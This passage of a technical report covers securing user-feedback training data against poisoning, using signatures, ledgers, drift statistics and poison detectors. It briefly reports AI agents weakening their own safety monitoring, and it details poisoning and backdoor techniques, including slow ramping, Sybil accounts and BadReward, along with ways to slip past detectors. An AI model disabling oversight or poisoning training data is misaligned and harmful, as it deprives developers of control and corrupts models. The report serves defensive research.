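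2. The server also sends the user's software a signed receipt with the response ID, the account, the session and an expiry time.
3. The software returns the receipt with the rating.
4. The server checks the signature and the expiry time, confirms that the account and session match, and rejects any receipt it has seen before. It then signs the complete record and adds it to the log.

With this in place, a script cannot rate a response that the server never sent, or use one receipt 200 times. An attacker also cannot attach their own text to a thumbs-up. This last protection is the most valuable, because an attacker who could choose the text would be writing the training data directly.

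The receipts do not stop someone who gets real responses and rates them, so all 200 of the attacker's ratings in the invented example would have valid receipts. A receipt shows only that software with access to the session returned a signal, not that a person read the response or pressed the button.

Implicit feedback is harder to verify. Tencent's code completion system learns from the final code, which its server did not write. The server can confirm that it made a suggestion at that point in the file, but it depends on the plug-in to report the final text, and a modified plug-in could report anything.

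### From records to checkpoints

Feedback changes on its way to training, as filters drop records, scripts remove passwords and models trim text. If a program edits a record in place, the signature created at capture no longer matches, and an auditor cannot tell routine cleaning from tampering. The usual solution is to keep the original unchanged and save the edited version as a new record. The new record contains the hash of the old one, the version of the code that made the change, and the identity of the person or program that ran it.

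The log should also cover the records that filters discard. A root over the final training set protects the records in it, but does not reveal a filter written to discard every complaint about one topic. Tencent trains on only a small fraction of its users' requests, so such a filter could go unnoticed among the many it discards. Logging how many records were discarded for each reason would also help catch honest mistakes, and might have exposed Cursor's problem with invalid tool calls earlier.

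Lineage is the part of provenance that links each checkpoint to the records used to train it. The ledger in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* starts with a Merkle root over the IDs of all training documents. After each training step, or at chosen checkpoints, the program adds an entry with the documents used, the model's test results and a cryptographic commitment to the new weights, such as a hash. The hash chain described above links these entries.

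The IDs in such a scheme must depend on each document's content. If they are serial numbers, someone can rewrite a document without changing its number or the root.

In continual training, the ledger must also show which checkpoint each new one started from, because a feedback record's influence carries over to later versions. If training produces a checkpoint every five hours, more than 30 later checkpoints will descend from a poisoned batch within a week. Developers need to know which ones these are when choosing a version to restore.

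Some teams already use ordinary software tools to keep such links. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a shift from editable logs towards records that others can verify. One of its examples, LIFEDATA, uses version control to store datasets, checkpoints and annotator information together.

A ledger records what the training program reported, which may be false. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* acknowledges that its ledger does not prove that anyone carried out the training correctly. An earlier technique called proof-of-learning tried to verify this by having the trainer save intermediate checkpoints and the data used between them, so that a verifier could repeat part of the training and compare the results. According to *SciCheck* (2026), later researchers found that an adversary can construct logs that pass this check with less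 work than honest training takes. Lineage is therefore most reliable when the developer trusts the training job and wants to trace bad data that came from elsewhere.

### The people behind the accounts

A complete record identifies an account, but one person may control many accounts. In a Sybil attack, one party creates many identities so that a system treats them as independent people. This undermines any control that counts accounts, including limits on each contributor's share of the data. In the invented example, the attacker's 200 votes would stand out if they all came from one account, but would look like the opinions of 200 customers if they came from 200 accounts.

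Developers can make false accounts harder to create by asking for a phone number, a payment card or an identity document. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* suggests that even strict checks can be evaded. Its reporters investigated a black market in accounts at Outlier, a Scale AI-owned company that recruits people to train AI models, and at similar firms. New workers must provide identity documents, tax details and a local phone number. Sellers look for residents of the right country who will lend their identity, then use residential proxies to make their traffic appear to come from a home there. One seller said he set up ten accounts a day, and another man complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his.

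These numbers come from people with a reason to exaggerate, and the reporters never obtained a working account. In one test, they stopped when Outlier asked for a photo ID. In another, they paid $100 to a seller who then demanded $50 more. Still, the complaint about 40 blocked accounts suggests that some people operate accounts in bulk and that Outlier blocks at least some of those accounts. The buyers mostly wanted the higher wages paid in Europe and North America. An attacker could buy accounts in the same market, but would find it easier to target a chatbot that asks only for an email address.

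Identity checks at registration also do not show who does the work later. Some of the Kenyan workers who spoke to AlgorithmWatch used accounts registered to people in Canada or Italy. One gave the account owner half the pay.

### Hired annotators and ratings made by AI

Developers often buy feedback through vendors, who hire the annotators. The vendor can sign the file it delivers, but the signature proves only that the file came from that vendor. Futurism reports, from internal documents obtained by the magazine *Inc.*, that between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors submitted large amounts of spam to a Scale AI programme that was supposed to employ experts to train Google's models. The spam included gibberish and reasoning written by GPT models, and many of the spammers were still paid.

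Some contractors who train AI models secretly use AI to do the work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports interviews with contractors who worked on OpenAI's models through outside companies. Two of them said their employers had dismissed people for using AI. Mercor, one of the companies, said it removes anyone it confirms has used AI. Supervisors look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and unusually fast work. An internal document forbids supervisors to use AI detectors, which it describes as unreliable. The contractors' accounts are anonymous and do not show how common the practice is.

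In a survey reported in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers had noticed some that came from language models. Among those with more than five years' experience, the figure was 60%, so less experienced researchers may have missed cases. The clues they mentioned most often were an AI-like style and unusually fast completion. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in part of it.

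Those clues depend on written answers that take time to produce, so they don't work for a thumbs-up, which has no style and which an honest user can give in a second. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for ratings and multiple-choice answers that measures whether people agree with each other more than AI answers can explain.

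Suppose two honest annotators each choose between answers A and B on many questions. The developer asks an AI model the same questions and keeps those on which it chose A. On these questions, each annotator chooses A 70% of the time, and the two agree 80% of the time. If their answers were independent, they would still agree 58% of the time, because 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The score is the difference, 0.22. An annotator who copies the AI always chooses A on these questions, and so agrees with an honest annotator 70% of the time, whether the developer compares their answers to the same question or to different ones. The copier's score is therefore zero.

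The method performed best of those Zhang and colleagues compared on simulated groups of honest and cheating workers. It works when cheats copy an AI or answer at random, and when the developer uses the same AI model as the cheats. It is less reliable against someone who works out the honest answer first and then decides when to lie, as a skilled attacker would. It also requires several people to answer the same questions. A developer can arrange that with hired annotators, but chatbot users mostly see different responses.

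An annotator who uses AI to save time is not poisoning the data, because they are trying to finish the work rather than change the model, but the developer still receives a machine's judgement after paying for a human's. Another contractor who spoke to Cox, and who had trained models for several companies, clearly did intend harm. This person sometimes chose the worst response on purpose, but doubted that it made much difference with hundreds of other people rating. The provenance of those ratings would have looked normal, because they came from a real person with a legitimate account.

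### Why signed data is not necessarily safe

It is tempting to treat signed data as safe data. That conclusion rests on six premises, and signatures support only the first two.

1. **Every record used in training has a valid signature.** A developer can enforce this by making the training job refuse anything else.
2. **A valid signature means that nobody has changed the record since signing.** This is true as long as the private key stays secret. It applies to individual records, so detecting deletions still requires a published root.
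3. **The signed record shows what the contributor did.** This is often false, because nothing protects a record before someone signs it. RLinf's plug-in, for example, can record a distracted user as having rejected a suggestion, and a signature would preserve that error perfectly.
4. **The contributor is the person named in the record.** Borrowed accounts and Sybil attacks break this link.
5. **The contributor gave honest feedback.** The votes in *LLM Hypnosis* would pass every integrity check, and so would the saboteur's ratings.
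6. **Honest and unaltered feedback produces a safe model.** Kongsilp's simulated customers were sincere when they thanked an agent for failed work.

The first two premises are still worth securing, since they block the database attacks that do the most damage per record, but it is dangerous to read more into them. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from the industry group that developed Content Credentials for images and video, recommends storing a dataset's hash in a signed credential to verify that a poisoning attack has not modified the data. This works for changes made after the credential is created. But the guidance also counts adding malicious data as poisoning, and a credential created after malicious records arrived would protect them along with everything else.

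### Who can write to the pipeline

Ali and Cassioli assume that the data's owner is honest, keeps the private key safe and publishes the root before any attacker acts. Inside a company, an attacker may hold the key or tamper with the data before the root is published. A developer who relies on signatures therefore needs to know who and what can write to each part of the pipeline. These include database administrators, engineers who maintain the filters, vendors who upload files, and scripts that restore backups or move data between systems. The scripts are easy to forget and often have broad permissions.

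Separating duties is the most useful step. If the people who run the database cannot use the signing key, and the service that holds the key accepts only new records, no single employee can alter an old record and sign it again. Two employees working together still could, but a root published before they acted would expose the change.

AI agents belong on the list too, because they may work with the permissions of the engineer who started them. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An agent that edits filters or moves feedback data should have its own account and key, so that an auditor can tell its changes from the engineer's. The agent should not have permission to change the log or the code that checks the log.

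### What security agencies recommend

The US National Security Agency (NSA) published advice on these questions in May 2025, together with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and the national cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily operations, such as defence contractors, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The recommendations that matter most for feedback are:

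- Sign the original data, including data for reinforcement learning from human feedback, using methods that will withstand quantum computers. Whoever revises the data should sign the new version.
- Keep the history of changes in a signed, append-only ledger, so that no single party can alter the data unnoticed.
- Verify and validate again whenever new data or user feedback enters the model, and protect that feedback as carefully as other training data.
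- Check the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, stop the training and audit the whole database.
- Protect the data against insiders as well as outside attackers from the moment it arrives.

The agencies define integrity more broadly than this report does, because they include provenance and compliance with the organisation's own rules. Comparing hashes alone would not meet their definition.

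The advice on user feedback is brief, and much of the detail concerns datasets collected from the web. It does not cover how to link a rating to a response or how much testing is enough. If a model is retrained every five hours, the third recommendation means a new round of validation almost five times a day.

The order of screening and signing also needs adapting for live feedback. For outside datasets, the NSA and its partners recommend checking for malicious material first, then signing the data as it comes in. A product that collects live ratings has to sign each one within moments, before anyone can examine it. A developer could sign each rating twice, once at capture to establish what arrived and again after screening to show that it passed.

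Standards for signing models have advanced further than standards for signing data. OpenSSF (2025), an industry foundation for open-source software security, released a specification for signing models in June 2025 and planned to add information such as the sources of training data. In a conference talk that month, contributors to the project described extending signing to datasets, with the hashes of all related files in one signed list. A developer could then search for every model trained on a poisoned dataset.

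A 2026 Internet-Draft by Sharif covers signatures for training data, model weights and each model output. Signed outputs would be especially useful for feedback, because the user's software could return the signed output with the rating as proof of what the model wrote. However, an Internet-Draft is only a proposal, and anyone can submit one.

### Privacy and deletion

Provenance data such as the account, session and exact time makes it easier to identify the user behind a feedback record. The prompts alone can be sensitive. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported that people hired to improve OpenAI's models read real ChatGPT conversations containing personal information.

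A common compromise is to replace the account name with a pseudonym computed from the name and a secret key that a separate team holds. Reviewers can then see that 40 votes came from the same contributor without knowing who it was. Changing the key every month improves privacy further but gives each contributor a new pseudonym, so the votes of an attacker who spreads them over a year appear to come from twelve different people.

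Deletion conflicts with the log more directly. Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased, but an append-only log is designed to make erasure visible. If the contributor of record 6 asks for its deletion and the developer removes it from the tree, the root changes exactly as it would after an attack. The NSA and its partners acknowledge that developers may need to delete old data from an append-only database even without a legal request.

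To allow deletion, developers usually keep only hashes in the log and the records themselves in ordinary storage. If the developer deletes record 6 but keeps its hash, h6, the root stays the same and the proofs for the other seven records still work. The developer also adds a signed entry recording who authorised the deletion and when, so that an auditor can distinguish it from tampering.

A hash kept after its record is deleted can still reveal the user's rating. A rating has few possible values, so someone who knows the account, the response and the time could hash the record with a thumbs-up and with a thumbs-down and see which result matches. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random number to each record before hashing it and deletes that number along with the record. Whether the hash still legally counts as personal data may depend on what else the developer has kept.

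Another method is to encrypt each record with its own key and destroy the key when someone asks for deletion. This also makes copies in old backups unreadable, without the difficult work of finding each one. It fails if anyone has kept a copy of the key or an unencrypted version of the record, for example in a training file. A third option is to start a new log each month and delete each log after a fixed period, keeping only its root.

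Ali and Cassioli's design can store the data on IPFS, a public file-sharing network where anyone can download and keep it. That may suit an open dataset but not private conversations. The design also records the file's name in a blockchain entry that cannot be changed, so the name should not identify anyone.

Deletion can also help an attacker. Someone could submit poisoned ratings, wait until a checkpoint has been trained on them, and then ask the developer to erase the records. The ratings would still affect the model's weights. The log would still show that the records had existed and which checkpoints had used them, but an investigator could no longer read them. Trail of Bits' *Datasig* (2025) could partly help, because it produces compact fingerprints that can be used to compare datasets without storing the data. A fingerprint could show whether a surviving copy matches the training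 data, but it could not be used to reconstruct a rating if no copy survives.

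## Telling an attack from ordinary change in the data

One person could have planned 200 votes even if each has a valid signature. To find out, a developer has to examine the votes together and compare this cycle's batch of feedback with earlier ones. The comparison may reveal a distribution shift, which is a change in how often each kind of record occurs. Both honest drift and poisoning produce these shifts.

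*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) separates changes in the inputs, *p*(*x*), from changes in the labels for given inputs, *p*(*y* | *x*). For feedback, *x* is a prompt with its response and *y* is the rating, so *p*(*x*) changes when people ask about different things and *p*(*y* | *x*) changes when they rate the same responses differently. An attacker who adds approving votes on one topic changes both, because the topic becomes more common and its ratings improve.

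### Two hundred votes among 100,000

The simplest test compares the share of positive ratings with the usual share:

*z* = (*p* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*),

where *p* is the observed share, *p*₀ the usual one and *n* the number of ratings. The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of chance variation. Chance alone takes *z* beyond 2 in one direction or the other about 4.6% of the time.

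In the invented example, 90% of the 100,000 honest ratings are positive, which gives a standard error of 0.095 percentage points. The attacker's 200 votes raise the share by 0.02 points, about a fifth of the standard error, which is too small for any test of the overall approval rate to detect.

But all 200 votes concern one topic. Suppose it normally gets 500 ratings, 450 of them positive. With the attack's votes, 650 of 700 are positive, a rise of 2.9 percentage points. The standard error is 1.3 points for 500 ratings and 1.1 for 700, so the rise is between 2 and 2.5 standard errors. The number of ratings also goes up by 40%, which is a stronger signal if the topic's volume is usually steady.

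This calculation assumes that the developer knows the usual rate exactly. If the developer estimates it from only the previous cycle's 500 ratings, that estimate has its own random error, and *z* falls to about 1.8.

### The price of slicing

The developer doesn't know which topic an attacker will choose, so they have to test all of them. With 10,000 topics, an alarm set at two standard errors fires about 455 times per cycle when nothing is wrong. On a five-hour cycle, that is more than 2,000 false alarms a day.

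Most topics would also be very small, since 100,000 ratings spread over 10,000 topics average ten each. At that size the formula is only a rough guide. Seven or fewer positive ratings out of ten would trigger the alarm, and that happens by chance about 7% of the time. The developer could ignore topics with few ratings, but an attacker probably needs the fewest ratings to influence those. Volume is a better signal there, because 200 ratings would stand out in a topic that normally gets ten.

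Raising the threshold to 3.9 standard errors cuts the false alarms to about one per cycle, but it also hides the attack. In the topic with 500 honest ratings, an attacker could add about 340 positive votes before the approval rate was likely to cross the new threshold.

Real traffic varies more than the formula assumes, because ratings are not independent. If 100 users give five ratings each and every user always votes the same way, the 500 ratings carry only as much information as 100. The standard error is then 3 points instead of 1.3, and the attack's 2.9-point rise looks like noise. Approval may also depend on the hour and the day of the week. If the true variation is twice what the formula predicts, the original alarm fires for nearly a third of topics. Developers can instead base the alarm on the variation measured in past cycles at the same hour and weekday, which reduces false alarms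 but makes real attacks harder to detect.

### Testing more than the approval rate

Other properties of the ratings, such as account age, often reveal more than approval does. Suppose 5% of ratings usually come from accounts less than a week old, and the attacker opened 200 new accounts. In the targeted topic, the share of ratings from new accounts rises to 32%.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can detect such a change in any numerical feature. For every age *x*, it finds the share of accounts in each batch that are no older than *x*, and then takes the largest gap between the two shares:

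*D* = max |*F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*)|.

Here *D* is at least 0.27. For batches of 700 and 500 ratings, chance alone pushes *D* above 0.08 only 5% of the time, so this is very strong evidence of a difference. In the full batch, the share from new accounts rises only from 5% to 5.2%, and the test again detects no difference.

The population stability index (PSI) works on categories. It compares the expected share *e* of each category with the actual share *a*:

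PSI = Σ (*a*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ) ln(*a*ᵢ/*e*ᵢ).

By a convention from credit scoring, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large shift. For the targeted topic, the PSI is 0.60 when the ratings are divided into those from new and older accounts. It is 0.01 when they are divided into positive and negative, so a developer following the convention would ignore the change. The convention also does not adjust for sample size, so seven positive ratings out of ten, when the usual rate is 90%, count as a large shift, with a PSI of 0.27.

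Prompts and responses need a different approach, since text does not fall into natural categories. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then compares the two batches:

MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)].

*x* and *x*′ are embeddings from the old batch, *y* and *y*′ are from the new one, E means the average, and *k* measures the similarity of two embeddings. A common choice for *k* is exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²/2σ²), where σ sets how close two texts must be to count as similar. If the batches have the same distribution, texts are as similar between batches as within them, and the result is zero. To see how large the result can be by chance, the developer pools the texts, splits them at random many times and repeats the calculation for each split.

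MMD also shows why small amounts of poison are hard to detect in a large batch. If a share ε of the new batch is poisoned and the rest has not changed, MMD² equals ε² times its value for pure poison. In the full batch, ε is 0.2%, so MMD² is only about four millionths of that value. Within the targeted topic, it is 8% of that value. Even then, the test works only if the attacker's texts differ from ordinary ones. The prompts in *LLM Hypnosis*, which asked the model to repeat one of two statements, would form a recognisable group, but an attacker could reword them.

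### Small changes that last

All these tests look at one batch at a time and can miss a small change that continues for many cycles. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence instead. If *z*ₜ is the number of standard errors by which cycle *t* exceeds the usual rate, the chart computes

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*)

and raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a limit *h*. In this formula *k* is a small allowance that stops chance variation from piling up. The Page-Hinkley test, one of more than a dozen drift detectors that Korycki and Krawczyk review, also accumulates differences in this way.

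With the common settings *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, a lasting rise of one standard error adds about 0.5 to the chart's total each cycle, so the alarm comes after about ten cycles, or two days on a five-hour cycle. By then the model has trained on all ten batches, unless the developer holds data back, which has its own drawbacks. If the attacker sends 200 votes every cycle, the overall approval rate stays only 0.2 standard errors above normal. That is less than the 0.5 the chart subtracts each cycle, so the total does not build up. A separate chart for each topic would detect this attack better, but each chart gives a false alarm about once in 940 cycles, so 10,000 charts would give about ten false alarms per cycle.

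### Why a shift does not reveal its cause

Korycki and Krawczyk describe honest change that happens step by step as a mixture,

*p*ₜ = (1 − αₜ)*D*₀ + αₜ*D*₁,

where *D*₀ is the old distribution, *D*₁ the new one, and α rises from 0 to 1. An attacker who slowly increases the share of poisoned ratings produces the same formula, except that α stops at a few per cent. Existing drift detectors, they point out, measure how far two distributions differ without examining what the new records contain. A more sensitive test would find smaller shifts but would be no better at explaining them.

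Korycki and Krawczyk's own detector is a small neural network that learns the structure of recent data and tracks changes in how well it can reconstruct new batches. They designed its training to give poisoned records less influence, and report that it withstood simulated attacks well. However, those tests used standard classification data, where each item has a correct label, which thumbs-up votes lack. They also warn that poisoned records that form a coherent pattern of their own will get past methods that look for outliers or noise.

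According to NSA's guidance, gradual change is more likely to be drift, and abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack. This rule of thumb helps detect attackers who want quick results, but it can misclassify both drift and attacks. One of the guidance's own examples of drift, a data field that switches from miles to kilometres, would cause a sudden jump, and a patient attacker can make poisoning look gradual.

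For a feedback system, several ordinary events can resemble the attack in the invented example.

| Cause | What looks suspicious | What can tell it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Product launch | Many new accounts and more ratings | The change begins at launch and reaches many topics |
| News event | A surge of ratings on one topic | Established users take part, and their prompts vary |
| New checkpoint | Higher approval on one topic | Approval rises only among users who have the new version |
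| Attack | Any of these | The extra votes come from linked accounts or similar prompts |

An A/B test is especially useful for the third case. If the new checkpoint gives better answers, users who still have the old one will not become more satisfied. News and attacks can affect both groups, so the test does not distinguish news from an attack.

An attack and an ordinary change can also happen at the same time. Bursztein writes that attackers are quick to probe new products and features, so an attack may coincide with a surge of honest new users. A developer who attributes every anomaly in launch week to those users would miss the attack.

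### Evidence beyond the size of the shift

The easiest extra evidence to check is often whether the change is concentrated in a few sources. Bursztein gives the example of the Massachusetts lottery. In 2005, a group from MIT discovered that tickets for one game became worth more than their price whenever the jackpot was shared out. The group bought so many tickets that it triggered a payout three weeks early, and the lottery noticed that the purchases came from very few shops.

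In the targeted topic, a single account that cast all 200 votes would supply 29% of the ratings. If the attacker uses 200 accounts instead, no single account stands out, but the accounts may share a creation date, a network address or a payment card. The attacker can buy older accounts so that their age doesn't raise suspicion, but these cost more. Votes that all arrive within ten minutes can also reveal the attack, but spreading them over a day leaves about 42 per five-hour cycle, which raises the topic's volume by only 8%. A determined attacker could use any of these disguises, though each makes the attack slower or more expensive.

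Even strong evidence leaves some doubt when false alarms are common. Suppose that one of 456 alarms comes from an attack, and that a burst of new accounts appears in half of all attacks but only 1% of honest shifts. Seeing the burst multiplies the odds of an attack by 50, but they are still about nine to one against. A second, independent sign that is 20 times more common in attacks would bring the odds to about two to one in favour. In practice the signs are rarely independent, because a product launch can bring new accounts and a burst of votes at the same moment. Investigators therefore need the release calendar and the news as well as the statistics. Detectors that score single records can help them choose which of the topic's 700 ratings to examine first.

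An attacker may even want to set off the alarm, because a developer who responds by discarding the topic's data loses 500 honest votes along with the attacker's 200. Korycki and Krawczyk describe a related problem in which poisoned data that looks like a new trend can use up the time and money available for expert labelling, even if the experts recognise every poisoned item.

A drift detector can also let poisoned data into training. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, study a system that learns to recognise malicious software. Its drift detector picks out the new programs least like the existing training data, and the system adds these to the next training set. The attacker submits harmless programs containing a hidden trigger. Analysts correctly label them as harmless, but the classifier may then learn to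 classify any program with the trigger as harmless. However, some attacks that worked on the classifier worked poorly against the drift detector. A product that gives unusual feedback priority in training would be open to a similar attack.

### Slow poisoning

Every test of this kind needs reference data to show what is normal. If that data comes from recent feedback, an attacker can change it too.

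Suppose an attacker adds 20 votes to the 500-rating topic in the first cycle, 40 in the second and so on, reaching 200 in the tenth. Hiding the attack this way takes 1,100 votes in all, but the number of ratings never grows by more than 4% from one cycle to the next, and approval never rises by more than 0.4 points. After two days the attacker is sending the same 200 votes per cycle that stood out earlier, yet a detector that compares each cycle only with the previous one finds no unusual change.

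*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) demonstrated this kind of attack on a detector for floods of malicious network traffic. The paper called it "Boiling Frog" poisoning, after the folk tale about a frog in slowly heated water. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in the data, and it flagged anything that did not fit them as an anomaly. Each week it relearned the patterns from the previous week's traffic, excluding anything it had flagged.

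The attacker wanted to send a flood along one route without detection. In the weeks before, they added growing amounts of meaningless traffic to that route, so the detector came to treat large swings there as normal. Before the poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. After three weeks in which the attacker raised traffic by 5% a week, it missed 50%, and at 15% a week it missed more than 70%.

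Removing flagged data before retraining helped little. Under the slower schedules, the detector rejected only about 5% of the added traffic each week. It rejected more under the 15% schedule at first, but after a month of training on poisoned data, that rate had also fallen to about 5%. An attacker who added all the traffic in one week had to raise traffic by about 18% to reach the same 50%. Three weekly increases of 5% compound to about 16%, which is nearly as much, so going slowly probably helped the attacker mainly because no single week looked abnormal.

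These results came from simulated traffic with stable weekly patterns. Rubinstein and colleagues also had six months of real measurements from Abilene, an American research network, but that traffic changed so much that the detector worked inconsistently from week to week even without an attacker. They considered stable traffic the easy case for the detector, which makes its failure on the simulated traffic more worrying.

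Their defence replaced averages with statistics that extreme values barely affect. PCA looks for directions in which the data has a large standard deviation, and a few huge values can inflate that. ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation instead:

MAD = 1.486 × median(|*r*ᵢ − median(*r*)|).

If someone changes the 5 in 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 500, the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) stay the same, but the standard deviation rises more than a hundredfold. ANTIDOTE performed about as well as ordinary PCA on clean data and much better under poisoning. An earlier summary by the same group, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), found that letting PCA learn more patterns did not protect it.

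A developer could use the median approval rate of the last 30 cycles as the reference, so that a few poisoned cycles have little effect. But the median moves once about half of those cycles are poisoned, so this too only slows a persistent attacker.

How well slow poisoning works depends on the detector and on what the attacker controls. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives mathematical bounds on how effective poisoning can be against a detector that measures how far each new item lies from the centre of past data. An unconstrained attacker can poison this detector effectively, but external constraints can make the attack arbitrarily difficult. One constraint the paper analyses is a limit on the attacker's share of the traffic. The equivalent for feedback would be a cap on each contributor.

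### Fixed, rolling and protected references

An attacker's new votes do not change a fixed reference, such as the feedback from one month last year. In the example of slow poisoning, the tenth cycle would still show 40% more ratings than the reference. But as users and models change, honest feedback also moves away from the reference, until the alarm is always on.

A detector with a fixed reference can still miss slow change. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) gradually corrupted the sensor readings of simulated robots and compared their prediction errors with those from a clean period at the start of each run. As the drift got faster, the detectors went from almost never catching it to almost always catching it within a narrow range of speeds. This threshold may partly reflect the length of the runs, since slower drift had only 700 steps to build up. One fragile robot typically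 fell before the detectors had enough data to react. Similarly, a model that retrains every few hours could be damaged before its alarm goes off if the alarm needs evidence from several retraining cycles.

Hong also found that no detector flagged drift that rose and fell regularly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because steady drift at the same setting grew to 700 times the peak of the regular rise and fall. Attackers could still alternate between poisoned and clean cycles to keep a cumulative total low, so it is worth repeating the test with drifts of similar size.

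A rolling reference, such as the last 30 days of data, adapts to legitimate change, but poisoned data also enters it and starts to look normal. Leaving a gap between the reference and the current batch delays this. If the reference always ends a month ago, an attacker has to keep up the poisoning for a month before it starts to look normal, and the developer has that long to notice. The gap also causes more false alarms after every legitimate change, because the reference takes longer to reflect it.

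*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) analyses a defence that checks the data from one task to the next. It proves that learning still converges if the share of poisoned tasks shrinks towards zero as tasks accumulate. The proof therefore does not cover an attacker who poisons one cycle in ten indefinitely, which for a product with a five-hour cycle is one poisoned batch about every two days.

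A protected reference contains only data that outside contributors cannot influence. For example, the developer could pay trusted annotators to rate a random sample of current responses each week. If public ratings of responses on a topic rise while the annotators' ratings of responses on that topic stay the same, something other than better answers probably caused the rise.

A reference set taken from the incoming feedback is not protected, because the attacker's records end up in it too. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) shows this problem in image classifiers that learn one task after another. With clean data, accuracy was almost the same on the developer's validation images and on separate test images. After poisoning, accuracy on the clean test images fell sharply, but a real developer would have only the validation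 images, which might be poisoned too.

Trusted annotators are expensive and may not represent the users, so a gap between the two groups' feedback can also come from honest disagreement. A protected set also needs regular additions, each of which could introduce poisoned data. A practical arrangement uses a rolling reference to detect sudden changes, a fixed one to detect slow changes, and a small protected set for topics on which the first two give conflicting results.

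## Scoring individual records and contributors

In the invented example, a batch test can narrow the search to one topic with 700 ratings, 200 of them from the attacker, but the developer still has to decide which of the 700 to keep. A record-level detector scores how suspicious each record is, and a contributor-level detector scores the account that sent it. Researchers designed most record-level detectors for image classifiers, where poisoned pictures often leave a clear mark inside the trained model. These methods have mostly done badly on feedback.

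### What each detector measures

| Detector | Flags a record when | Works only if |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | The model fits it unusually badly | Poisoned records are harder to learn than clean ones |
| Nearest neighbours | Its label differs from the labels of the most similar records | Most of those neighbours are clean |
| Spectral signature | It lies far out along the direction in which the data varies most | The poison causes much of that variation |
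| Activation clustering | It falls in the smaller of two groups within its class | Poisoned records form a small group of their own |
| Influence function | Training on it pushes the model towards a particular bad answer | The developer knows which answer to look for |
| Reward-model disagreement | A reward model trained on trusted data predicts a different rating | Trusted data exists, and honest people agree with it |
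| AI judge | A language model that reads it finds something wrong | The fault is visible in the text |

The neighbour, spectral and clustering methods all compare records by their embeddings, or by their activations, the lists of intermediate values that the trained model computes as it reads them. To find spectral signatures, the developer looks for the direction *v* in which these lists vary most and scores record *i* by

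*s*ᵢ = (*v* · (*h*ᵢ − μ))²,

where *h*ᵢ is the record's list and μ is the average list. The developer then removes the records with the highest scores. This suits a backdoor in an image classifier, because the trigger alone decides the answer. The last layers of the network amplify it, and the poisoned pictures end up far from the rest.

An influence function estimates how the model's loss on some test case *t* would change if record *z* counted slightly more in training:

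−∇L(*t*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*).

The gradient ∇L shows how the loss on an example changes with each weight, and the matrix H describes how the training loss curves. If *t* is the attacker's false claim, a strongly negative value means that *z* made the model more likely to state it. H has a row and a column for every weight, which comes to 49 quintillion entries for a model with 7 billion weights, so developers have to approximate it. Choosing *t* is a bigger difficulty, because a developer screening a new batch does not know which claim to test. Once users have complained about an invented animal, the developer can trace that claim to the records that caused it.

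### Results on preference data

Pathmanathan and colleagues tried several of these ideas against their backdoor attack on text preferences, with 5% of the pairs poisoned. The spectral test did not separate the poisoned pairs from the clean ones, even though the backdoor worked. The researchers also grouped the pairs by their gradients. The only groups that were mostly poisoned had one to five pairs each, so removing them would have helped very little.

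Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest training loss missed most of the poison. Removing the 10% with the lowest loss caught about 60% of it when the attacker had chosen the most damaging pairs to flip, perhaps because the model had learned those pairs especially well. About 30% of the removed pairs would then be poisoned, which is a respectable precision. But this filter failed when the attacker chose pairs at random, and a developer would have to know in advance whether to remove the pairs with the highest or lowest loss.

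The most detailed comparison of detectors on preference data is in *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which describes BadReward, an attack on models that generate images. The attacker takes a good picture of fruit, for example, and changes each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. The picture looks the same to a person, but a common image encoder represents it much like a picture of strawberries. The attacker submits it next to a worse picture, and honest annotators prefer it. Their labels are correct, so checking for disagreement with other people's preferences would not reveal the attack. In one test, training on data in which 2% of the pairs were poisoned this way raised the share of "fruit" pictures that contained strawberries from 6% to 90%.

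The researchers then tried six ways to find the poisoned pairs. They summarised each method's performance with the AUROC, the chance that a random poisoned pair gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Suspicion score | AUROC | Poison caught at a 1% false positive rate | Poison caught at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred image is far from typical images | 0.808 | 6.4% | 23.8% |
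| Difference between the two images is far from typical | 0.529 | 1.1% | 5.3% |
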